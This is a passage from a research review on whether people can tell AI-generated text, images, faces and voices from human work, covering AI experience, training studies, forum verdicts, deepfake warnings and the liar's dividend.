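One attitude question did predict accuracy among the Czech participants without feedback. People who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically correct text had higher odds of a correct answer, by 26% for each step on a seven-point scale. This result was strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the researchers tested nine attitudes. Russell's experts also relied on AI's correct grammar. Perhaps accuracy depends on whether people have noticed something true about AI prose, and how often they use AI is a poor guide to that.

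Zaitsu and colleagues asked a question closer to Russell's, namely how often people use language models for writing. Among 390 Japanese adults, frequency of use made little difference to accuracy. But each participant judged seven AI texts and only one human text, so someone who called everything AI would have scored 88%. The scores therefore depend more on readiness to say "AI" than on ability to tell the difference. Zaitsu and colleagues also cite an essay contest where members of the editorial board had trouble telling AI essays from human ones, but those with experience of language models did better.

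### Portraits

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) is the largest study to find an advantage for people who use AI often. It had 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 judge 20 portraits each. Half were photographs, and the rest came from the versions of ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 available in July 2025. Average accuracy was 85.2%. The results for phone users imply a hit rate of about 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 15%, which gives a d′ of around 2.

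People who reported more exposure to AI tended to be better at telling it from humans. The correlation between exposure and accuracy was 0.25 among people who took the test on a phone and 0.13 among those who used a computer. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with exposure, which is about 6% on phones and under 2% on computers. Confidence was more strongly correlated with accuracy, at 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers.

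Age explains part of the link. Older participants reported less exposure, and among phone users accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age. Kim and Kim fitted a model for phone users that accounted for age, sex, confidence, attitude to AI and the cues people said they used. In that model, a person one standard deviation higher in exposure was only 0.07 standard deviations higher in accuracy.

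Comparing only equally confident people may hide some of the benefit of using AI, because use could make people better at spotting it, and being better could make them more confident. Participants also rated their confidence after judging the portraits but before seeing their scores, so the ratings may partly reflect how easy they found the test.

Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, found no advantage for people with more AI experience. In their AI Face Test, people see a real face and an AI face side by side for 1.5 seconds and pick the real one. In the first of two studies, each with 250 people, AI experience had a correlation of −0.03 with the score, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.10. This rules out a link as strong as the one Kim and Kim found on phones, but not one close to the weaker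 link they found on computers.

Two differences between the studies may help explain the conflict. Chow and colleagues tested people aged 18 to 45, which leaves less room for age to create a link between exposure and accuracy. They also used faces from StyleGAN, an older generator, because newer faces would have left most people close to guessing. Someone who makes pictures with ChatGPT or Midjourney has probably seen few StyleGAN faces, or at least few that they knew to be artificial. (The experience score is also a mixture. It averages answers about AI use, familiarity with assistants such as Siri, technical knowledge and confidence.)

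Object recognition, the ability to tell apart things that look alike, did predict success. The researchers measured it with invented objects called Ziggerins and Greebles, so experience with real objects could not help. Its correlation with the test score was about 0.2 in both studies. In a model that corrects for measurement error, its weight was 0.49 in the first study, but the supplement shows that this falls to 0.17 if the sample includes people who failed attention checks. Including them hardly changed the second study's estimate. Intelligence, which only the second study measured, had no clear relationship with the score.

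People who took the AI Face Test again a week later got similar scores (a correlation of 0.70), so people differ consistently at this task, for reasons that seem to have little to do with AI experience. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* goes further and quotes Gauthier as saying that even "technology training" did not help, but the researchers gave people a questionnaire and didn't train anybody.

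*Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) found, in a follow-up with ChatGPT-4o faces, that most people could separate the AI faces from poor-quality webcam photographs. But they often mixed up which group was which, taking the more polished AI faces for the real ones. People with better object recognition were more likely to get the labels right. Using ChatGPT might also prevent this mix-up, because anyone who has asked it for a portrait knows what its portraits look like. Gauthier does not report whether AI users made the mistake less often.

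### Does the skill carry over to voices?

If using AI gave people a general ability to spot it, those who were good at spotting AI-generated faces should also be good at spotting AI-generated voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on both. Participants judged 65% of the faces correctly (d′ of 0.85) and 54% of the voices (d′ of 0.20). Skill with faces accounted for only 2% of the variation in skill with voices, a relationship that narrowly missed statistical significance.

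The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. Each person heard only 20 real and 20 cloned voices, and most scored close to chance. With so few trials, luck alone would produce most of the variation in the voice scores, which would prevent them from correlating strongly with anything. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate link between the two skills. Still, it provides no evidence that an editor who recognises ChatGPT's prose would also recognise a cloned voice on the telephone.

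### Why a survey of users can't establish the cause

Even a reliable correlation between AI use and accuracy would not show that use improves accuracy, because being good at spotting AI text can also lead people to use AI more. For example, a proofreader who immediately sees what is wrong with a chatbot's draft can earn money fixing such drafts, and may therefore work with AI text more than someone who sees nothing to fix.

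Other traits may also make people both more likely to use AI and better at spotting it. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reports that how well people recognise AI text varies with their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not tell AI news from human news overall, but those who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate. If a survey asks only about AI use, the effect of either trait could be mistaken for an effect of use.

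How people join a study can also distort its result. Kim and Kim's test spread through social media and rewarded players with a title based on their score. Suppose some people joined because they were keen on AI and others because they had always been good at spotting fakes. The participants who rarely used AI would then be unusually good at it, and the measured correlation between use and skill would be too low.

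Self-reported use is also a crude measure. "Daily" can mean one question about a recipe or eight hours of editing. Such random errors weaken the measured correlation, as do short tests. If a survey question captured half of the real variation in use, and a 20-portrait test captured half of the real variation in skill, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25. The small correlations in these studies are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit from use or with none.

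Short of randomly assigning people to use AI, researchers could improve on Russell's design by choosing readers for their experience, regardless of their scores. They could recruit a hundred professional editors, half of whom regularly edit AI text, check that both groups edit human text equally well, and give everyone the same articles. Usage logs would be better than asking people how often they use AI.

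### Editing text and looking at pictures

If using AI does teach people to recognise it, the kind of use probably matters more than the amount. Someone who edits AI text has to read every sentence, decide what is wrong with it and change it, and then sees the same phrases again in later drafts. Editors also work on human writing, often in the same week, so they see examples of both and know which is which.

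People who generate pictures get much less practice of this sort. They check whether the result shows what they asked for, then keep it or try again. Few repair the skin texture by hand. People who only come across AI pictures online aren't even told which ones are AI-made. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), in a discussion of earlier research, similarly reports that more contact with mixed human and AI content online does not improve detection of AI text, and may make it seem more human.

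Verbal habits are also easier to name and remember than visual cues, and a reader can keep a list of suspicious words. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, the cues most reliably linked to accuracy were "texture" and "painting-like appearance", but two people who tick the same box may be looking at different things.

This would explain why the clearest advantage appeared among people who edit text, and why the results for faces are weak and inconsistent. But nobody seems to have directly compared editing with other kinds of use, and Russell's experts may have been good readers to begin with.

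### Do young and heavy users overrate themselves?

*Gen Z's Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You'd Expect* (Dozier, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, which showed people a pair of stock headshots and a pair of AI-generated ones. Respondents aged 18 to 34 were overwhelmingly confident that they could detect AI content, but 80% identified the AI images "only 50 percent of the time". Guessing would produce the same rate, although two AI images are too few to measure anyone's ability. Dozier gives no scores for older people or heavy users, so the poll can't show whether youth or AI use makes people overconfident.

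Ivory's participants, all aged 30 or younger, were slightly more confident about voices than about faces, although they were much worse at voices. Those who were confident on one task were usually confident on the other, even though their skill barely carried over, so confidence seems to have depended more on the person than on the evidence. Overconfidence isn't limited to young people. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, including 36 with exceptional face-recognition ability, and reports that most people believe they can spot AI faces.

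As for heavy users, the little evidence there is suggests that they have better grounds for their confidence than other people do. Russell's four non-experts rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average while doing little better than guessing. The experts rated theirs at 4.4 and were nearly always right. Their average fell to 4.2 with o1-Pro, so they noticed that the task had become harder. In Kim and Kim's study, too, more confident people were more accurate. (All of these people knew that they were looking for AI, so their results may not carry over to unprompted detection.)

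The greater danger for experienced users may be a change in the model that writes the text. Reader 3 failed to identify nearly all of o1-Pro's articles as AI-written and, without feedback, had no way to discover the mistakes.

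## Does practice or training improve detection, and does the gain last?

People can learn to recognise AI text within about 20 attempts if they find out each time whether they were right. The clearest evidence is the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues. They randomly assigned people to see either the right answer after every pair of passages or only a summary of their results at the end. Neither group got any advice about what to look for.

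The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it (d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19, respectively). The test was a forced choice, so a greater readiness to say "AI" can't explain the difference.

The 65.1% also understates what people had learned by the end, since it includes the first few pairs, before feedback could help. In the group with feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, which would take a typical person from roughly 54% correct at the start to 74% at the end. The actual results varied a lot from trial to trial, though. Accuracy didn't improve in the group without feedback.

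### Why the surest answers were the worst

Feedback made little difference to people's average confidence, which was slightly over 4 on a 7-point scale in both groups. But when people without feedback gave the highest rating, they were wrong more than half the time. The most confident answers from people who received feedback were much more accurate.

To do worse than guessing, people must be following a rule that points the wrong way. One such rule concerned readability. Participants found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time, but they tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. If an AI passage read far more smoothly than its neighbour, this rule would have given a wrong answer that felt obvious. (This is an inference, since participants said which passage was more readable but not by how much.)

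Feedback weakened people's tendency to assume that the more readable passage was human, but didn't eliminate it. Among people without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times higher when they found the human passage more readable than when they found the AI passage more readable. With feedback, the odds were about three times higher. People without feedback also seem to have expected AI to write formal, tightly connected prose, like an official document. Those features had much less influence on people who received feedback.

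A few people without feedback were wrong on most of the pairs. Some were probably unlucky, but others may have been able to tell the passages apart and mistaken the AI passage for the human one, like the people in Gauthier's study who took polished AI faces for real ones. Such a person needs only a few corrections to turn a bad score into a good one. This could be why people improved so quickly. If so, feedback mostly corrected their assumptions and did less to make them better readers.

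It is less clear whether feedback gives people an accurate sense of their own ability. In a model that accounts for readability and other factors, each step up in confidence went with 13% lower odds of a correct answer among people without feedback and 9% higher odds among people with it, though the 9% increase was too small to distinguish from no effect. Feedback clearly reduced false confidence, but it may not have taught people to recognize when they were likely to be right.

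### Lessons on the flaws of AI pictures

Training for images usually consists of pointing out typical flaws, as in the half-hour lesson that Kamali and colleagues tested on intelligence analysts. They reported an inflated 9-point gain in overall accuracy and a 14.2-point gain on real photographs. They concluded that the analysts improved mainly by mistaking fewer real photographs for AI-generated images.

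The 14.2 points are inflated in the same way. When each set of images is compared with itself, accuracy on real photographs rose from about 67% to 71% in set A and from 61% to 63% in set B. Accuracy on AI images rose from about 78% to 87% in set A and from 77% to 84% in set B. The lesson therefore improved accuracy by about 3 points on real photographs and 8 points on AI images, which reverses the paper's conclusion. The paper's signal detection results, a higher d′ with little change in c, fit these smaller figures well.

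The analysts caught more AI images without wrongly flagging more real ones, which is still a good result. The lesson included real photographs with flaws such as compression damage, which may have prevented extra false alarms by teaching analysts not to treat every oddity as proof of AI. Their written reasons also became more specific. Before the lesson, analysts wrote reasons such as "fingers" or "something looks off", while one wrote "chair seats don't levitate, usually" afterwards.

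Analysts who often used generative AI gained about 7 points from the lesson, compared with 3 for those who rarely used it. Using AI might make people quicker to learn, but each group had only about ten analysts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) found a much less favourable trade-off. They showed 184 people 32 faces, half of them synthetic. Halfway through, 95 randomly chosen participants took a lesson and the other 89 had a coffee break. The lesson taught people to examine a face region by region, starting with the ears, and to look for flaws such as mismatched earrings or glasses that merge into the skin.

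After the lesson, the trained group caught 79% of synthetic faces, up from 57%, but it also wrongly flagged 37% of real faces, up from 22%. The group that had coffee hardly changed. The trained group's overall accuracy ended less than 3 points above the coffee group's, a difference that could be chance. Based on the group averages, the trained group's d′ rose from about 0.94 to 1.15, while its c fell from 0.30 to −0.24. The lesson may have made people slightly better at telling the faces apart, but it mainly made them more likely to call any face synthetic.

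### Super-recognisers

Some people have much more to gain from the same training. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five minutes of training to ordinary viewers and to super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Participants saw six synthetic faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth. They then judged ten faces, learning after each one whether they were right, and looked at the flaws again.

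Some participants judged faces one at a time, and others picked the synthetic face from a pair. The table gives their average d′.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, single faces | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary viewers, single faces | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, pairs | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary viewers, pairs | −0.32 | −0.09 |

Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than chance, which is hyperrealism in the strict sense. Training raised them to chance, which was an improvement but still of no practical use. Super-recognisers gained about as much, but they started at chance, so training gave them a usable skill. When shown single faces, trained super-recognisers caught 64% of the synthetic ones, compared with 41% for untrained super-recognisers. Their averages imply that false alarms stayed at around 37%.

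The researchers recruited separate samples of trained and untrained participants for each version of the test, so differences other than training could have affected the results. The trained super-recognisers don't seem to have been more talented, because they scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some tests of face recognition.

Trained people also spent about twice as long on each face. Ordinary viewers typically took 3.0 seconds after training, compared with 1.6 seconds without it. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from looking longer, and the slower viewers among the trained ordinary group did better. But trained super-recognisers showed no such link, so time probably isn't the whole explanation.

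### Five short lessons on the same pictures

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which part of the training worked. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons directly. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of the lessons or to none, then asked them to judge ten AI images and five real ones. Two weeks later, 764 of them judged a different set of images.

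One lesson was a written list of five types of flaw, such as merged fingers or impossible reflections. Another added an example picture for each type. A third turned the same pictures and descriptions into a game in which people had 30 seconds to click on each flaw. In the feedback lesson, people judged the five AI pictures and five real photographs, and found out after each one whether they were right. The last lesson was a paragraph explaining how image generators work.

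| | AI images caught | Real images called fake | AI images caught two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61% | 16% | 64% |
| Written list of flaws | 69% | 17% | 68% |
| List with example pictures | 74% | 20% | 68% |
| Flaw-finding game | 66% | 19% | 62% |
| Judgements with feedback | 60% | 16% | 64% |
| How generators work | 64% | 16% | 64% |

Only the two lists of flaws brought a statistically significant improvement. The list with pictures did best, with a gain of 13 percentage points, but some of that gain came from a greater readiness to say "fake". The group averages give a d′ (a measure of ability that excludes this readiness) of about 1.28 without a lesson, 1.44 with the written list and 1.49 with the pictures. The pictures therefore added less to people's ability than the hit rates suggest.

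Geissler and colleagues conclude that none of the lessons made people more sceptical of real images, but their tests were inconclusive. For the list with pictures, the confidence interval runs from a slight improvement on real images to a loss of about 9 points.

Feedback on its own did not improve accuracy, but it may have raised confidence. People in the feedback group rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, compared with 68 for those without a lesson, though the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the practice pictures had obvious flaws, and one was the famous fake of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Getting easy pictures right could have convinced people that they were good at detection without teaching them anything new.

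### A large gain from two examples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, report a large improvement after almost no training. They had 192 people judge 120 images, showed them two more, and then tested them again. The share of AI images people recognised rose from 42% to 56%, and accuracy on real images rose from 78% to 82%.

The two examples may have contributed little to the improvement. No group took both tests without seeing them, so the improvement could have come from practice. The second test may also have reused images from the first. In the first round, one group judged 120 images of everyday scenes and another judged 120 images of subjects such as wars and disasters. The paper counts 240 test images in total, which would leave no new ones for the second round. Its description of the examples doesn't mention labels, so participants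 may not have learned which images were AI-generated.

The skill people learned also seems quite specific. A third of the images were originals, a third had passed through social media several times, and a third were scans or photographs of prints and screens. Among people who judged everyday scenes, recognition of AI images hardly changed for originals (65% to 66%), but rose from 47% to 66% for images from social media and from 42% to 63% for scans and photographs. These people mainly got better at recognising AI images that had been degraded by sharing or copying, which is useful online but different from learning to recognise a generator's work.

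### Voices that the brain separates and the listener doesn't

Training may change how the brain responds to AI speech without much changing how well people can tell it from human speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences from three human speakers and AI clones of their voices. They then listened to 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI" and judged another 297 sentences. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity during both tests.

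Sensitivity to the difference between human and AI speech rose from a d′ of 0.38 before training to 0.54 after. The overall effect of training narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), so a modest improvement remains possible. The change was clearer in the brain recordings. The brain's tracking of the sound did not differ significantly between human speech and the AI clones before training, but afterwards it differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Other analyses of the same recordings found little or no difference.

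Human speech varied more strongly in loudness than AI speech at rates of roughly 5 to 12 times a second. The listeners' brains may have begun to register this difference, but the listeners couldn't yet use it to answer more accurately. In the terms of Zhao and colleagues, that would be a failure of readout.

But the study had no untrained group, so the change in brain activity may have come from hearing hundreds of sentences rather than from the labels. Listeners' bias towards one answer also changed a lot, but the direction is unclear. Taken literally, the published values mean that listeners became less willing to answer either "human" or "AI", which is impossible when those are the only two options.

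This experiment was also a weak test of feedback. During training, listeners heard correct labels but made no judgements, so they never discovered a mistake.

### Feedback, named flaws or repetition

The table puts the experiments on a common scale. The values for Rehman and colleagues, Geissler and colleagues, and Li and colleagues are approximate because they are calculated from group averages. A negative change in c means people became more inclined to say "AI".

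| | Training | Compared with | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milička and colleagues | Feedback, text | Random group without feedback | +0.36 | Not measurable |
| Geissler and colleagues | Feedback, images | Random group without a lesson | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Geissler and colleagues | Written flaws | Random group without a lesson | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| Geissler and colleagues | Flaws with pictures | Random group without a lesson | +0.21 | −0.26 |
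| Rehman and colleagues | Flaws with pictures | Same people before | +0.20 | −0.53 |
| Kamali and colleagues | Flaws with pictures | Same people before | +0.36 | −0.12 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | Flaws and feedback | Separate untrained sample | +0.71 | −0.34 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | Flaws and feedback | Separate untrained sample | +0.42 | −0.35 |
| Li and colleagues | Two examples | Same people before | +0.50 | −0.10 |
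| Yang and colleagues | Labelled voices | Same people before | +0.15 | Unclear |

The three largest gains come from experiments without a randomly assigned control group. Where there was one, the improvements in d′ were mostly around 0.2. (The coffee-break group of Rehman and colleagues gained about 0.01, so practice doesn't explain their result.)

Feedback improved detection of AI text but not of AI images, so it doesn't guarantee learning. The Czech participants got more feedback, and many of them started with a false belief, which the right answers could expose. A person who expects clumsy prose from a chatbot will soon notice that the smooth passages are usually the AI ones. But being told ten times whether a picture is real or fake doesn't show which detail mattered, such as the hand, the lighting or the lettering, while naming the flaws does. This explanation fits the results, but nobody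 has tested it by giving feedback and named flaws separately for both text and images.

An earlier experiment with text by Clark and colleagues, which Milička and colleagues summarise, also suggests that examples matter. Participants received written instructions, labelled examples with explanations, or a labelled pair to compare, and only the examples with explanations improved performance significantly. For faces, Gray and colleagues describe a study by Bray and colleagues in which groups given labelled examples or written advice scored around 60%, against 51% for the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The way a lesson presents its material matters too, since the flaw-finding game contained the same pictures and descriptions as the most successful list but brought no clear benefit.

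Repetition alone did very little. The Czech group without feedback didn't improve from one trial to the next, nor did the group that had coffee between its two sets of faces. In the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, people who got no lesson did about as well on their second visit as on their first. Players of Kim and Kim's portrait game also improved little over repeated sessions. Their feedback was a final score, which couldn't show them which portraits they had misjudged. They also averaged about 85%, which left them less room to improve than people who start close to guessing.

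### Two weeks later

Most of these experiments tested people immediately after the training, so they can't show whether anyone kept the skill. Geissler and colleagues tested people after two weeks and found that none of the five trained groups was significantly better than the group without a lesson.

People who studied the list with pictures still caught about 5 percentage points more AI images than people without a lesson, down from 13. Those who read the written list were also almost 5 points ahead. With around 130 to 145 people left in each group, chance alone could produce gaps of that size. The benefit of the pictures probably shrank, but the results are consistent with either a small lasting benefit or none.

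Training had a longer-lasting effect in a 2024 study by Seabrooke and colleagues. According to Gray and colleagues, it greatly improved ordinary people's detection of synthetic faces, and the improvement lasted at least 20 days. The two results don't show why the benefit of one kind of training lasted longer, and neither covers the months or years over which people would need the skill at work.

Repeating the training might help, as repetition does with most learning. Rehman and colleagues suggest testing repeated sessions, since their study, like most of the others, used only one.

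### Generators that weren't in the lesson

Training is of little use if it helps people detect only the output of the generator that produced the examples. To test for this, an experiment would train people on one generator and compare their improvement on it with their improvement on a newer one. None of these experiments did that. The Czech participants both practised and were scored on GPT-4o. The analysts' lesson and test both used images from the same generation of systems, such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

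Geissler and colleagues come closest to testing whether training carries over to other image generators. Four of their five example pictures came from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, but the test also included Midjourney images and viral fakes. The lists of flaws improved performance on this mixture, so people probably weren't just memorising how DALL-E 3 images look. But the overall score doesn't show how much people improved at detecting images from other generators, and all the images came from roughly the same period.

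Rehman and colleagues taught people about the flaws of two types of image generator and measured detection separately for each. For faces from the older StyleGAN2, the share that trained people caught rose from 25% to 63%. For faces from a diffusion model, the type behind most current image tools, it rose from 89% to 95%, which wasn't significantly better than the control group. People already recognised nearly all of the diffusion faces, so the small gain doesn't mean the lesson failed. Each half of the test also had only four faces of each type.

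Gray and colleagues found that training with single faces also helped people choose between two faces. So the skill carried over to a different task, but the AI-generated faces in both tasks came from StyleGAN3.

Training may stop helping people spot fakes once the visible flaws are gone, as research on morphed passport photographs suggests. A morphed photograph blends two people's faces so that both can use the same document. Gray and colleagues describe one experiment in which training helped people spot morphs that still had blurred hair and jawlines. In another, the researchers removed such obvious flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs such as smooth skin, but the training had no effect. Training to detect AI images also depends on visible flaws, which developers of image generators are trying to remove.

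Practice with feedback has one advantage over a fixed list of signs, because it can use images from the newest generator. Someone who practises on this month's images can discover that an old sign no longer works. But the learner has to keep practising, and somebody has to keep supplying new images with the right answers. Russell's expert who failed when the generator changed had plenty of experience but no such answers to learn from.

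### Practice without answers

People get a lot of practice at telling AI from human work in daily life, but they rarely find out whether they were right. They seldom learn that a picture they took for a photograph was AI-generated, or that a person wrote the text they suspected was AI's. Even a teacher who asks a student about a suspicious essay may not find out, because a student who used AI may deny it, just as an honest student would.

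The fakes people find out about are also a poor sample, because a fake is more likely to be exposed if it is clumsy, or famous like the picture of the Pope. People who learn about AI images mainly from exposed fakes may come to expect obvious flaws or absurd scenes, and feel reassured when a picture has neither. People could also become overconfident, because they remember the fakes they caught and don't know about the ones they missed.

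People who passively encounter AI content are like the experimental groups that judged item after item without learning the answers. Those groups didn't improve, and in the Czech experiment people without feedback kept using a false rule that made them least accurate when they were most confident. There is little reason to expect that seeing more AI content will teach people to recognise it.

These groups also don't show that passive exposure makes people worse at detection. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but they judged a few dozen items at most, over one or two short sessions. Years of exposure to unlabelled AI content could still make people worse, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to detect that.

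## Does exposure make people suspicious of real people and real content?

Over a year, an online community devoted to spotting AI became more likely to mistake real pictures and videos for AI. Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, post pictures, videos and audio clips and try to work out together which are real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, analysed the forum's activity from May 2025 to April 2026, a far longer period than any of the training experiments covered.

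Most posters want help with an item they are unsure about. Others already know the answer and challenge members to guess it. In a challenge, a bot privately collects the answer from the poster and withholds it for at least 12 hours. It also converts the comments into a score from 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI). Elmas counted a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI". Of 898 challenges, 285 had both a verified answer and a score.

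The community judged 72.3% of the 285 items correctly. It caught 95 of the 119 AI items (a hit rate of 79.8%), but it also called 55 of the 166 real items AI (a false-alarm rate of 33.1%). The z-scores of these rates are 0.84 and −0.44, so d′ is about 1.27 and c about −0.20. As a group, the members could tell AI from real items fairly well, but they leaned towards calling items AI.

In ordinary experiments with images, people tend to have the opposite bias. The table compares the forum with participants in Geissler and colleagues' experiment who received no lesson, and with participants in Li and colleagues' study who judged everyday scenes. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from group totals or averages.

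| | AI items caught | Real items called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/RealOrAI, community verdicts | 80% | 33% | 1.27 | −0.20 |
| r/RealOrAI, individual comments | 78% | 45% | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Geissler and colleagues, no lesson | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | +0.35 |
| Li and colleagues, everyday scenes | 58% | 20% | 1.05 | +0.32 |

The forum was about as good at telling AI from real items as Geissler's participants, but much more inclined to say "AI". This doesn't show that exposure made its members suspicious. Suspicious people may be more likely to join such a forum. Posters also have a reason to choose real pictures that look fake, since an obviously real photograph makes a poor challenge. The row for individual comments also exaggerates the tendency to say "AI", because it covers only comments that gave a reason, which the forum requires only from people who say "AI".

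### A year on r/RealOrAI

Over the year, the odds that the community would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month (0.15 in log-odds, p = 0.007), and the odds that it would catch an AI item rose by about 14% a month (0.13, p = 0.056). When both rates rise like this, c (the threshold for calling an item AI) falls, and d′ (the ability to tell AI items from real ones) stays about the same.

As a rough estimate, if the year's average rates applied at its midpoint, the false-alarm rate would have risen from about 18% to 53% and the hit rate from about 66% to 89%. The criterion would have moved from about +0.3 to −0.7, and d′ would have fallen from about 1.3 to 1.15. The true change was probably smaller, because the average score for real items rose by only 1.3 percentage points a month, and that increase was not statistically significant.

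The evidence about ability is much weaker. Judging from the p-values, the members' ability to tell AI from real items, measured by d′, could have risen or fallen by about 1 over the year, a huge change, without the study detecting it.

Elmas writes in the paper's introduction that accuracy declined but describes it as steady in the discussion, and the regression found no statistically significant decline (p = 0.22). Even a real decline wouldn't prove that members had lost any ability. There were more real items than AI ones, so members who became more willing to answer "AI" would lose more correct answers than they gained.

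Improving generators don't easily explain the trend, since they should have made AI items harder to catch, yet the hit rate seems to have risen. But posters may have become better at finding real pictures that look fake, which would raise false alarms without anyone becoming more suspicious. The forum also grew quickly, so the people commenting in April 2026 may not be the ones who commented in May 2025. And because commenters can read each other's answers, a few confident commenters may sway a verdict.

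Forum members may misjudge so many real items because they rarely use the arguments that tend to lead to a verdict of "real". Among about 10,700 comments that gave a reason, 70% pointed to something in the item itself, such as a strange hand or shadow. Only 4% traced where the item came from, which the forum discourages in challenges because it would spoil the game. Comments that traced the source concluded "AI" 32% of the time, compared with 53% for all the comments. People who claimed expertise in the subject, such as nurses or horse owners, were also more likely to say "real".

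### Warnings about deepfakes

People may become suspicious just from hearing about fakes. In 2020, when political deepfakes (realistic computer-made videos of people saying things they never said) were still uncommon, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested the effect of a general warning about them (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022).

In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched a video in which an actor posing as a politician promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. A random half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the video was fake.

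The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between the two increases could easily be chance, but a helpful warning would have raised the deepfake's rating more. People couldn't tell the two versions apart without a warning, and the warning didn't help them do so.

The second experiment used only a real clip. In it, Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised in 2002 to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for his party. The warning raised the share of viewers who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. It also reduced by 14 percentage points the share who correctly said he had ever supported access to abortion.

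These experiments probably overstate the effect a news report about deepfakes would have, because the warning appeared directly above the clip and a sensible viewer might take it as a hint about that clip. Ternovski and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted until people saw another video.

Studies that seem more favourable to warnings often leave out false alarms, where people judge real videos to be fake. The Conversation describes an experiment in which a written warning and an interactive game both made people less likely to believe a deepfake of either Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Without real videos for comparison, the result could mean that people had learned to recognise deepfakes or that they had stopped believing political videos. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) cites work by Lewis and colleagues in which warnings doubled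 people's success at identifying deepfakes, though almost 80% still failed. It also cites a study by Ng in which groups that were good at identifying deepfakes still tended to think real videos were fake.

Instruction doesn't have to make people distrust real material. The intelligence analysts who learned about flaws in AI images also became slightly better at recognising real photographs, and the lessons in Geissler and colleagues' experiment didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to share real images on social media. However, the lesson on synthetic faces by Rehman and colleagues sharply increased false alarms.

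A general warning leads people to expect fakes without teaching them how to recognise them. Simply encountering AI content may have much the same effect, while using AI can have the opposite effect. In a study by Russell and colleagues, frequent AI users wrongly flagged far fewer human articles as AI-generated than other readers did, though the researchers chose those users partly for their accuracy.

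### The liar's dividend

If people doubt real recordings, someone caught on video can escape blame by calling the recording a fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. A liar can benefit from it without anyone making a deepfake, as long as viewers know that deepfakes exist.

Schiff and colleagues ran the first series of experiments on whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. Participants read about or watched real incidents in which politicians made offensive or embarrassing statements, then read a response attributed to the politician. When the incident was reported in text, politicians who claimed it was misinformation won more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. When it was shown on video, claiming that so much online is fake brought no clear gain over silence, and accusing opponents of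 a smear helped in only some tests.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), Grohmann, Halle and Appel suspected that real videos are easier to deny than this result suggested, because about half of the videos had been somewhat familiar to viewers, and a familiar video is harder to deny. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, one of two real videos of little-known American politicians with slurred speech. The participants imagined finding the video on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

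Viewers rated the politicians' leadership ability higher after the false deepfake claim (4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale) than after the apology (3.0 for each). They were also more inclined to think that the video was manipulated after the deepfake claim. For the first politician, the average rating on this question was 5.2 after the claim and 4.1 after the apology, where 4 meant undecided. So even after the politician had apologised, viewers were on average undecided about whether this real video was manipulated.

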